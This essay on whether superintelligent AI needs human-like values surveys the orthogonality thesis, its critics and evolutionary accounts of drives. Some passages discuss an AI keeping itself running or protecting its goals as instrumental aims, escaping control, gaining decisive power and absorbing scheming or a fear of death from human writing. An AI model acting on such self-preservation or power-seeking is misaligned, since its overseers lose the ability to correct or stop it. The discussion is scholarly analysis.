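# Does a superintelligent AI need human-like values, or do values get in the way of problem solving?

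## What the question asks

Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how intelligence relates to values. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Melanie Mitchell claims that general intelligence cannot exist without values and social judgement. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom claims that a mind of any ability could have almost any goal.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, believes that general intelligence requires the emotions and biases that look like defects of human thinking, though she says she cannot prove it. Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford when he wrote his paper, claims that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the axes at right angles on a graph. On Mitchell's view, a machine that could outthink everyone alive would have acquired something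 like human good sense along the way. Bostrom's thesis implies that it might not have, and that its makers could not infer its aims from its intelligence.

Another view in this debate is that human-like feelings and preferences are a handicap. Mitchell attributes a version of it to Bostrom, to the AI researcher Stuart Russell and to writers who share their concerns. She describes them as speculating that a superhuman machine would think better without "bothersome human limitations" such as emotions, irrational biases and the need for sleep.

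### The terms

Intelligence is the ability to find effective means to goals across many kinds of situation. A person shows it by working out another way home when the trains stop, and then by persuading two angry neighbours to share a parking space the next morning. This definition is close to that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they looked for common features in the definitions that psychologists and computer scientists had proposed. They found that intelligence was repeatedly described as a property that an agent (a person, an animal or a program that acts) has in dealing with its surroundings, as related to success at some goal, and as dependent on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On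 the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still counts theirs among the definitions closest to a consensus.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out that such definitions do not specify the goal. By these definitions, a person who plans a bank robbery brilliantly is as intelligent as one who plans a hospital equally well.

Many researchers who study the human mind find that definition of intelligence too narrow. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) describes a meeting that Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer convened in spring 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Mitchell said that cognitive scientists use the word to mean something "much broader than just solving tasks", and Krakauer noted that art and science, which people pursue out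 of curiosity, are hard to break down into tasks. The choice of definition can settle the dispute in advance. The narrower definition leaves the question open, but if being intelligent includes choosing worthwhile goals, then a machine with worthless goals is unintelligent by definition, and no experiment could bear on the matter.

Values are lasting preferences that an agent uses to rank outcomes or actions. Someone who has paid extra for ten years for chocolate from farms that treat their workers well is probably acting on a value, while someone with a sudden craving for chocolate is not. Values need not be moral. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines them as "systematic preferences" and takes most of his examples from shopping, where a buyer weighs price, safety, looks, reliability and environmental harm, and often cannot satisfy every preference at once. He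 calls these values relative, because they only help to pick the better of several acceptable options. Absolute values demand or forbid something outright, such as the belief that parents must always care for their children.

Heylighen also separates "acquired preferences" from "inherent values". He grants that present AI systems have acquired preferences, which they get from their designers, users and the texts they learn from. He reserves inherent values for organisms, which must keep themselves alive. Both count as values on the broad definition, so a machine can have values whether or not it feels anything. Having a value is also different from knowing about it, since a con artist may know exactly what his victims care about without caring about any of it himself.

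Human-like values are values similar in content to those people hold, such as care for others, fairness, curiosity and fear of death. Someone who returns a lost wallet because its owner must be worried is acting on care for others. Bostrom lists several values that people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others and humility, and contrasts them with those of an imaginary superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. Human-like values are not necessarily good. Heylighen traces the struggle for wealth, power and status to an instinct for dominance that humans share with other social animals, and a machine with that instinct would also be human-like.

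A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves another goal. One of Bostrom's examples of an instrumental goal is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do this, but people do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Some goals, such as survival, can be either. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but a machine that doesn't might still have reason to stay in operation, because it could not finish its work if someone switched it off. Someone who saw only the behaviour might not be able to tell whether survival was a final or an instrumental goal.

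Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It would operate better than the best surgeon and negotiate better than the best diplomat. No everyday example has this range; a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Bostrom's definitions have varied. The one Mitchell quotes in her 2019 essay includes "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". A later one, which she gives in her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, requires only that the system greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The difference matters for a debate about values, because the older definition already includes values if wisdom includes knowing what is worth caring about.

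Real systems may also fit the term badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines to continue to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman abilities in others. If so, people could argue for a long time over whether a given machine qualifies.

### Three questions

People who argue about intelligence and values often run three questions together.

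Whether high intelligence can exist with any values, however strange, is a question about what is possible. One coherent example would be enough to answer yes, but it would not show what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis makes most combinations of goal and ability logically possible, but does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

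*Does a system need values in order to become highly intelligent?* This question is about how a mind develops. A child may learn arithmetic to please a teacher and still know it long after she stops caring what the teacher thinks. Similarly, a mind might need values while it is developing but not afterwards. Mitchell is mainly addressing this question when she predicts that a machine's objectives will develop together with its other qualities, through life in human society.

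*Do values make a finished system better or worse at solving problems?* The answer depends on the value, the problem, and how success is measured. Compassion may lead a surgeon to listen to her patient more carefully, but it may also make her hand shake when she operates. A chess player who lets a tearful child win has played badly if success means winning the game, but he may have succeeded if it means doing what he wanted.

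Whether a mind with utterly alien goals is possible, how it could be raised, and how well it would solve problems are separate questions. Someone could consistently hold that such a mind is possible, that raising one would require something like a childhood, and that it would then prove theorems as well as any other mind.

Separating the questions also shows that Mitchell and Bostrom contradict each other less directly than their statements suggest. The best-known example in this literature, Bostrom's machine that wants only to make paperclips, does have a value, though an absurd one. If Mitchell meant only that general intelligence requires values of some sort, Bostrom could agree with her. But she means more, since she speaks of social judgement and humanlike common sense. In the Quanta Magazine column she also objects to the idea of a machine that becomes superintelligent with no goals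 of its own and then waits for people to insert some. That is a fair objection to one way of imagining the future, but it doesn't address the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom words it, which is about how intelligence and final goals can be combined, not where the goals come from.

The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws a related distinction. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that weird minds are possible. But it rejects the claim that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving itself to remain bound to some thin goal left over from its training. So a person can agree with Bostrom about which minds are possible and still disagree with many of his readers about which to expect.

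### Some values, or human-like ones

The word "values" needs care here, because even a chess program designed only to win has to value some positions above others. Before each move, a typical program looks ahead at the positions that might follow, scores each by how promising it is, and chooses the move that leads to the best one. Heylighen counts about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer can follow them all to the end, so without some way to rank positions, a program would have no basis for choosing one move over another.

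The program needs a value in the broad sense, and it has one, since it ranks winning above drawing and drawing above losing. It does not need pity for the opponent, a sense of fair play, curiosity about untried openings or a fear of death. So even if a system needs *some* values to solve problems, it does not follow that it needs *human-like* ones.

The phrase "wants to win" is loose. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, warns against such shorthand and notes that the scientists behind AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, know that it has no human-like conception of winning. A reader who thinks that real wanting takes more than ranking positions may say that the chess program has no values at all, which would make the gap between skill and human-like values even wider.

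The chess program refutes an inference, but the conclusion could still be true, because general intelligence might need human-like values for reasons that don't arise in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and Mitchell has never denied that machines excel at it. Heylighen groups it with theorem proving and coding as well-structured problems, where he thinks more computing power helps greatly. He thinks it helps much less with decisions about people, markets or the weather.

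The distinction matters most for the questions about development and performance. A learner that improves by trial and error needs *some* preference almost by definition, because otherwise no result would count as a success. It is a bold claim that the learner needs to care for others or dread dying. Human-like values can also be tested separately. If a robot with a built-in preference for novelty explores a building faster than one without, that is evidence that something like curiosity helps, but it isn't evidence about fairness. Mitchell would resist separating values so neatly, since she regards human intelligence as tightly integrated. But in the 2021 paper she lists as an open question how far anyone can separate the emotions, objectives and other dimensions of human cognition.

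### What each kind of evidence can show

No superintelligence exists to examine, so all the evidence about one is indirect.

Argument can show whether a combination of intelligence and values is coherent, but seldom how likely anyone is to build it. Studies of people can show which abilities suffer when emotion or social feeling fails, but these studies cover only one species, with one evolutionary history, and researchers dispute how far the findings apply to machines. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, cautions against assuming that human traits are mere quirks of design, since some may be features that any generally intelligent system needs.

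Experimenters can change one preference in a machine and hold everything else fixed, which no one can do with a person, but their results apply primarily to the systems and tasks they tested. Extrapolation is riskier here than with people. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but not in current AI.

Observing systems in use can show how they behave under real pressures, but so many things differ at once that an observer can rarely tell whether values, training data or instructions caused a difference in behaviour. Surveys can show what people believe about a superintelligent AI, but their answers are only as reliable as the reasons behind them. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median answer gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060,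 though some researchers expected it much sooner and others much later.

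## Philosophical arguments for and against separating intelligence from values

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis in only a few pages, and his argument depends heavily on how he defines intelligence. He begins by warning against judging other minds by our own. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these.

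He then defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so he concludes that nearly every point on his graph of intelligence against final goals would represent a possible mind. The graph is only an illustration, since goals have no natural order.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

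Bostrom also predicts that a machine that only counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. He may be right, but his prediction does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. He does not think the thesis makes machines unpredictable. If competent designers gave a machine a goal, people could expect it to pursue that goal, and a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in a similarly modest way, as the claim that great intelligence does not *guarantee* any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

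### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The fact that a dog is in pain does not, by logic alone, imply that anyone ought to help it. The argument needs another premise, such as that people ought to relieve pain, and that premise already contains an "ought". So a machine could know everything about dogs, pain and veterinary medicine and still do nothing to help, without contradicting itself.

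Hume also thought, more importantly here, that beliefs motivate people to act only when combined with a desire. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, contrasts Hume's followers, who think that knowledge tells people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change those desires, with followers of Immanuel Kant, who think that the desires of rational beings would eventually converge.

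A reader who commented on the article objected that Hume was less rigid than it suggested. Someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds gin will stop wanting to when they learn it holds petrol. Hume's theory can explain this, because the person wanted to drink from the glass to get gin, and still wants gin. Similarly, a machine that learned a great deal might revise nearly all its plans but keep its final goals.

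Bostrom accepts Hume's support for the thesis but tries not to depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even have nothing that corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom does not prove that such machines could exist, but refuting the thesis requires ruling out all three kinds.

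### A route planner with two goals

A route planner shows how a goal can be separated from a search procedure. Suppose a driver can get from home to a harbour through either a motorway junction or a village on the cliffs. For each road, the planner has the travel time in minutes and a dullness score, which is lower for roads with better scenery.

| Road | Minutes | Dullness |
|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | 10 | 4 |
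| Junction to harbour | 20 | 5 |
| Home to cliff village | 25 | 1 |
| Cliff village to harbour | 30 | 1 |

A common procedure keeps a list of places, along with the lowest total cost found so far for reaching each one. It repeatedly removes the place with the lowest cost and adds the places one road further on. It stops when the place with the lowest cost is the destination.

If the driver asks for the fastest route, the list starts with the junction at 10 minutes and the village at 25. The planner checks the junction first and finds that the route through it reaches the harbour in 30 minutes. The village now has the shortest time on the list, but the route through it takes 55 minutes, so the planner keeps the 30-minute route and recommends the motorway.

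If the driver asks for the most scenic route, the list starts with the junction at 4 and the village at 1. The planner takes the village and finds the harbour at a total of 2. Since 2 is lower than the junction's 4, it stops and recommends the cliffs. The planner followed the same instructions both times, using a different column of numbers.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for any machine that works out how to maximise a score its programmers have written down, because the programmers can replace the score. He adds that humans and many possible machine designs, including neural networks, have no such separate part to replace, so the thesis needs other arguments in those cases.

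Some goals also require changes to how the planner works. If the driver enjoys the first cliff road but is bored by the third, the dullness of a road depends on which roads came before it, so the planner can no longer add up one fixed score per road. Its programmer has to change the procedure or the way the planner represents the journey.

### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be less efficient would not stay intelligent, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was would get nothing done. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

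He asks the reader to imagine a being with unlimited intelligence and resources and some strange goal. It designs a smaller machine, one that could exist in our world, to pursue this goal. The designer may be impossible, but if it would succeed, the machine it designs is possible. So anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is at least one goal for which all of the following hold:

- No efficient agent with this goal could exist in the real world.
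- A designer with the same goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not make one.
- A human society with a strong motive, great wealth and a million years to work on it could not make one either.
- A wealthy human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not do so itself.
- Alien societies would fail in the same ways.
- No course of reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for some actions and not others, could produce a highly capable agent with the goal.
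- Evolution could not produce one, whatever the surroundings.

The claim about a wealthy human society is especially hard to believe, since whole societies have organised themselves around building pyramids and fighting over relics. But Armstrong says the later claims all follow from the first, so a denier has only one bold claim to defend. Only someone who thinks some combination of intelligence and goal is impossible has to defend it. A critic who thinks superintelligent paperclip-makers would be rare, expensive or short-lived can reject every item on the list.

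Armstrong also points to scientists, whose morals have varied widely. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii was a trained microbiologist and Japanese army doctor who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. These cases count against the idea that intelligence makes people good. They are weaker evidence about goals that no human has ever had, since all these scientists belong to Bostrom's small cluster of human minds.

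### Legg and Hutter's formal measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence into a formula that separates ability from goals:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
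- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
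- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expected a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. If the rewards were swapped, it would score 0.075. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and nobody can compute it exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

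The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that, for any single environment, one could choose a language that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence doesn't include a goal of the agent's own. The environment issues rewards, and the agent's task is to collect them. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would have limited each agent to one goal. They admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judged the state of the world and rewarded the agent, much as pain arises inside a person who touches something hot, but they made this system part of the environment for simplicity. They therefore assume that ability and goals are separable, so citing their formula doesn't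 refute someone who doubts it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) illustrates how, under the assumption, the same skill can serve opposite goals. An agent that excels at minimizing reward is as hard to build as one that excels at maximizing it, because a designer can turn one into the other by replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r*.

### Why an agent with its own goals can score worse

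An agent that cares about something other than reward can do badly on this measure, however well it does by its own standards. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. A player who wants money always guesses one, which is right half the time, and earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who loves the number two for its own sake always guesses two, which is right a quarter of the time. She averages 25 cents and scores lower, because the measure counts only the money.

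Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards to be negative, so that an environment can punish an agent. They show how to choose the programming language so that every environment has a mirror image of equal complexity, in which each reward becomes an equally large punishment. They prove that an agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly zero, because it behaves identically in both environments and its gains and losses cancel out. A machine that calculated pi brilliantly but ignored its rewards would get the same score as one that always pressed the same button. An agent that pursued punishment as skilfully as others pursue reward would score below zero.

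The pi machine's score of zero does not show that having values makes a mind less intelligent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that the measure covers only agents whose success consists in the reward they get from the environment, since otherwise an agent could score well by having goals that are easy to satisfy. The pi machine scores zero because the test does not reward calculating pi, so the result shows only that a machine with its own goals may serve other people's goals poorly.

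### Would a clever enough mind discover moral truths?

An old objection to separating intelligence from goals is that a sufficiently clever mind would find out what is right and then do it. This argument works only if moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, is correct, and if a superintelligence would discover those truths and care about them. Internalism, the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it, supports the last condition.

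Supporters of the argument against separating intelligence from values compare ethics with mathematics. They say that we expect a superintelligence to master calculus, though nobody can see or touch a derivative, so it would be odd if it could not master ethics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson adds that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, people could not see education as a way to improve morally. He accepts that a machine might learn all of moral philosophy and never question its goal of making paperclips, but he does not think this is obvious.

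The comparison with mathematics is limited because a mistake in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, while a consistent set of cruel values need not lead to either. A reasoner who started with cruel values might therefore make them more and more consistent without getting any closer to the truth.

A superintelligence that discovered moral truths might still not act on them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be excellent at planning. If responding to moral truth requires some faculty beyond planning ability, a superintelligence could lack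 it.

A critic who says that a mind without human-like values would not be fully intelligent still has to show that a machine needs full intelligence to design a weapon or empty a bank account.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects the argument from realism and internalism because he thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. On a common version of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it, but that motive could be too weak to matter. A machine might also know which acts people call wrong without ever sincerely judging them to be wrong.

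Armstrong mentions another argument for the same conclusion, one A. Kornai took from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth claimed that anyone who acts needs freedom and well-being, must therefore claim a right to them, and, to be consistent, must grant the same right to everyone else who acts. The weak point is the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess program needs electricity to win, but it wouldn't contradict itself by cutting off its opponent's supply.

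Even if the objection succeeded, it might not show that a superintelligence would have *human-like* values. An Oxford University Press article raises the possibility that superintelligent machines might discover a god, or a purpose of the universe, to which humans are irrelevant. Machines that began as our friends might then reluctantly set us aside.

### Müller and Cannon: two notions of intelligence

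The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object instead to how people use the thesis. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) sets out the usual warning about AI as an argument with two premises: machines may become superintelligent and escape our control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon think that the claim about losing control requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the claim about goals requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion does not follow. If it keeps one meaning, they argue, at least one of the claims is false.

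A generally intelligent being can ask whether its goals are worth having, as people do when they quit a well-paid job they have come to despise. Most adults have this ability, so it would be strange to call a machine without it superintelligent. But if a machine could question its goals, we would need some reason to think it would keep pursuing a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

The usual reply is that the machine would have to judge its goals by some standard, and its only standard may be the goals themselves. If a machine wanted only paperclips and wondered whether to stop wanting them, it would notice that stopping would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom expects agents to preserve their final goals for this reason, though he allows exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it.

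A machine also probably does not need to evaluate its goals to escape control. Being good at a wide range of practical tasks, such as writing software, raising money and persuading people, might be enough. Müller and Cannon grant that instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their criticism works against anyone who assumes that a machine will surpass us at everything but, without saying so, makes an exception for thinking about goals. It is less effective against someone who uses the instrumental definition throughout and argues that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough.

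### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She calls this the "obliqueness thesis." She rejects a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite view, that all minds would come to share the same goals as they became more intelligent.

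Taylor argues that agents express their values in terms of what they believe exists. For example, a villager who wants above all to keep the forest spirits happy might study ecology and stop believing in spirits. She could then decide to protect the trees, keep up the old ceremonies for her grandmother's sake, or stop caring about the forest. What she learned made her old value unworkable, but it didn't determine what would replace it. Taylor expects something similar to happen to a machine that starts out with ideas like "paperclip" and later understands the world through a physics that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proposed ways to translate old values into new concepts, but Taylor finds them unsatisfactory.

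Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose that a man dislikes carrying an umbrella by 1 unit. He might put the chance of rain at 20 per cent and dislike getting wet by 10 units, or put the chance at 40 per cent and dislike it by 5. Either way, his expected loss without the umbrella is 2 units, so he takes it. Nobody could tell from this choice which description is right. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, we should be wary of assuming that values don't, though she regards this argument as weaker than some of her others. A defender of orthogonality can answer that the man may still have separate beliefs and desires, even if nobody can tell them apart by watching him.

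Taylor's thesis is compatible with the modest version of orthogonality, since she thinks something like a paperclip-maker is probably possible. The thesis also does not settle how strongly intelligence affects values. She guesses that the two are about 3 degrees from complete convergence, on a scale where 90 means independence, but says it is unclear what question she is answering. One reader suggested 60 degrees. Nobody knows how to measure the angle, so neither figure is strong evidence.

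Heylighen also rejects an "absolute separation" of intelligence and values, because organisms evolved to learn what they needed to survive.

### Would competition remove strange goals?

The April 2026 forum essay on selection pressure agrees with Taylor that intelligence changes values, but claims that it changes them in a particular direction. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip each time it revised its picture of the world, which would take time and computing power. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this work, and might win a long and ruthless competition. The essay concludes that the most capable minds would end up pursuing greater intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips.

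It also appeals to human history. Evolution gave our ancestors desires for food, sex and status, and their descendants built monasteries, invented birth control and spent heavily to study subatomic particles. On this account, a narrow goal becomes more abstract when a powerful intellect pursues it.

An obvious reply is that a paperclip-maker could also pursue intelligence as a means to more paperclips. The resources needed to remember what the paperclips were for might be tiny compared with those needed to run an advanced civilisation, and the essay contains no estimate of them. The human examples also support both sides, since people who pursue particle physics still enjoy simple pleasures such as cake.

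Competition might also end early if one system gained decisive power over all its rivals. That system could then keep a foolish goal with little fear of losing to a wiser competitor. The essay treats this as a serious difficulty, but argues that keeping such power would itself require constant thought. This is plausible, but a system can think hard about how to keep power without giving up the goal that the power serves.

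The prediction is relevant to whether a superintelligence would resemble us. A mind that valued understanding for its own sake would share one human value, something like curiosity, but it might not be kind at all.

### Do rational agents have goals at all?

Bostrom, Taylor and most of their critics assume that an intelligent agent has goals. Peli Grietzer questions this in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026). He claims that rational people act by taking part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than by pursuing final goals. In his account, each practice has its own actions, habits, resources and standards for judging what people do.

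Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes good mathematics as part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who looks for an elegant proof wants to advance mathematics, and she does so by doing mathematics well. Dividing her work into a final goal and the means to it would be artificial. Grietzer sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly.

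If he is right, such agents don't fit on Bostrom's graph, because they have no final goal to plot on the second axis. Standards and skill also develop together. A mathematician, for example, learns what makes a proof good partly by writing proofs.

This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. A practice still ranks some actions above others, so it contains values in the broad sense. That leaves open whether a very intelligent agent could devote itself to an alien or cruel practice, such as continually refining the manufacture of paperclips. Grietzer also accepts that agents that optimise for a goal, the kind that worries Bostrom, may be a natural kind of agent. He considers whether a machine devoted to mathematics would take over the planet to get more computing power. He thinks the practice of mathematics plausibly excludes this, but says the issue is not simple.

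A reader commenting in The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* suggests that if outsiders damage a practice by imposing their own standards on it, people who give machines human virtues may be doing the same. The commenter suspects that nobody knows what a practice native to machines would look like.

### Which versions of the thesis survive

Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, as Armstrong's example of an agent that wants to be less efficient shows. Apart from such cases, only one of these objections could refute the claim that a superintelligence *could* have almost any final goal. That objection requires moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would inevitably discover and obey, and no one has shown that such truths exist.

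People who could build superintelligent machines could probably build them with many different goals, though this is less certain. It is easy to see for a machine designed like the route planner. Armstrong says only that his arguments make it more likely for a neural network, which doesn't store its goal separately.

Some goals probably add difficulty beyond their own complexity. Taylor gives reasons to think that some goals fit some minds badly, especially once those minds revise their picture of the world. The added difficulty could still be small.

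None of these arguments supports the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. The name "orthogonality thesis" suggests that claim because statisticians often call uncorrelated quantities orthogonal. Engineers do not pick minds at random. If nearly all of them try to build helpful machines, and helpfulness is not much harder to build than any other goal, most intelligent machines could turn out helpful even though the thesis is true.

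The least settled claim is that a superintelligence would keep whatever final goal it started with. Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals supports this claim. Taylor's argument about changing concepts counts against it, because a machine whose concepts had changed might no longer be able to say what its original goal was, even if it wanted to protect that goal.

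## The evolutionary argument that values come from biological needs

Even if an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, it might have no urge to survive or to dominate others unless someone gave it one. Several scientists and philosophers expect this because of how humans and other animals came by their own urges. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans and other animals have drives for survival, resources and status because those drives helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
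2. AI systems have no such ancestry.
3. So AI systems will lack these drives unless someone adds them.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two statements alone. Polar bears are white because white fur helped their ancestors hunt, but snow is also white and did not evolve. The argument also needs the premise that such drives arise only through natural selection or deliberate design. Supporters rarely state this premise, and much of the dispute is about whether it is true.

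In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people mistake a circuit in the human brain for the nature of intelligence. Humans evolved through competition, so our reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The example shows that a clever and completely unselfish mind is possible, but not that engineers are likely to build one.

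The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule over others. They also note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are intelligent too, and live largely alone. Zador and LeCun infer that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

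These comparisons support the claim about dominance better than the claim about survival, since elephants try to stay alive. Pinker's remark that women are an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer has the same limitation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the remark approvingly in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation.

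Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that intelligence does not supply the goal. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun find the idea reassuring because they expect people to set the goals, whereas Bostrom worries that people will set the wrong ones.

### How living things came to have values

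Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion about AI drives, although he rejects the orthogonality thesis. He begins with the difference between living and non-living things. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal walks a long way to find water, and a plant grows deeper roots.

He attributes this difference to autopoiesis, or "self-production", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell continually rebuilds its own proteins and membrane. To do this it must take in food and get rid of waste, and it dies if the process stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell, even though it has no brain to judge them. Its membrane lets in useful molecules and keeps out harmful ones. A swimming bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated, and keeps doing so until conditions improve.

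More complicated animals have more complicated ways to tell good from bad. Suppose the animals of some species eat every berry they find. The ones that eat poisonous berries die, and over generations natural selection removes animals with that habit. If an animal instead finds the poisonous berries bitter, it can spit them out before they kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this sense of taste "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection.

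Vicarious selectors are imperfect, since a poisonous fruit may taste sweet. But animals that made such mistakes systematically tended to die out, and newer selectors came to supplement the older ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can imagine the pain will walk around the bush. Heylighen sees hunger, fear, attachment and curiosity as these selectors at work, and in humans he adds beliefs and social norms. He thinks even our sense of fairness and beauty has roots in instincts too old for us to explain.

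A language model doesn't have to maintain itself in this way. If the electricity failed, Heylighen says, the model would stop, and data centre staff would have to restore the power. Developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects them to flatter people rather than compete with them.

Heylighen's own account of training raises a difficulty for this argument. He describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, since responses that succeed become more likely and those that fail become less likely. A trained model therefore contains something like an animal's selectors, except that they stand in for human raters' approval instead of survival. Heylighen calls these acquired preferences. His account gives good reason to expect a machine's values to have a different source from ours, but less reason to expect them to be weak.

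Language models also learn from texts written by evolved creatures, many of whom feared death and wanted power. Heylighen thinks that models absorb ethical values from these texts. If so, they might also absorb something like a fear of death, although nobody intended this. Boudry partly concedes the point. He doubts that today's models have lasting motives, but he notes that humans lie and manipulate, that models train on human writing, and that a model playing a schemer could do real damage.

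### What it takes to care

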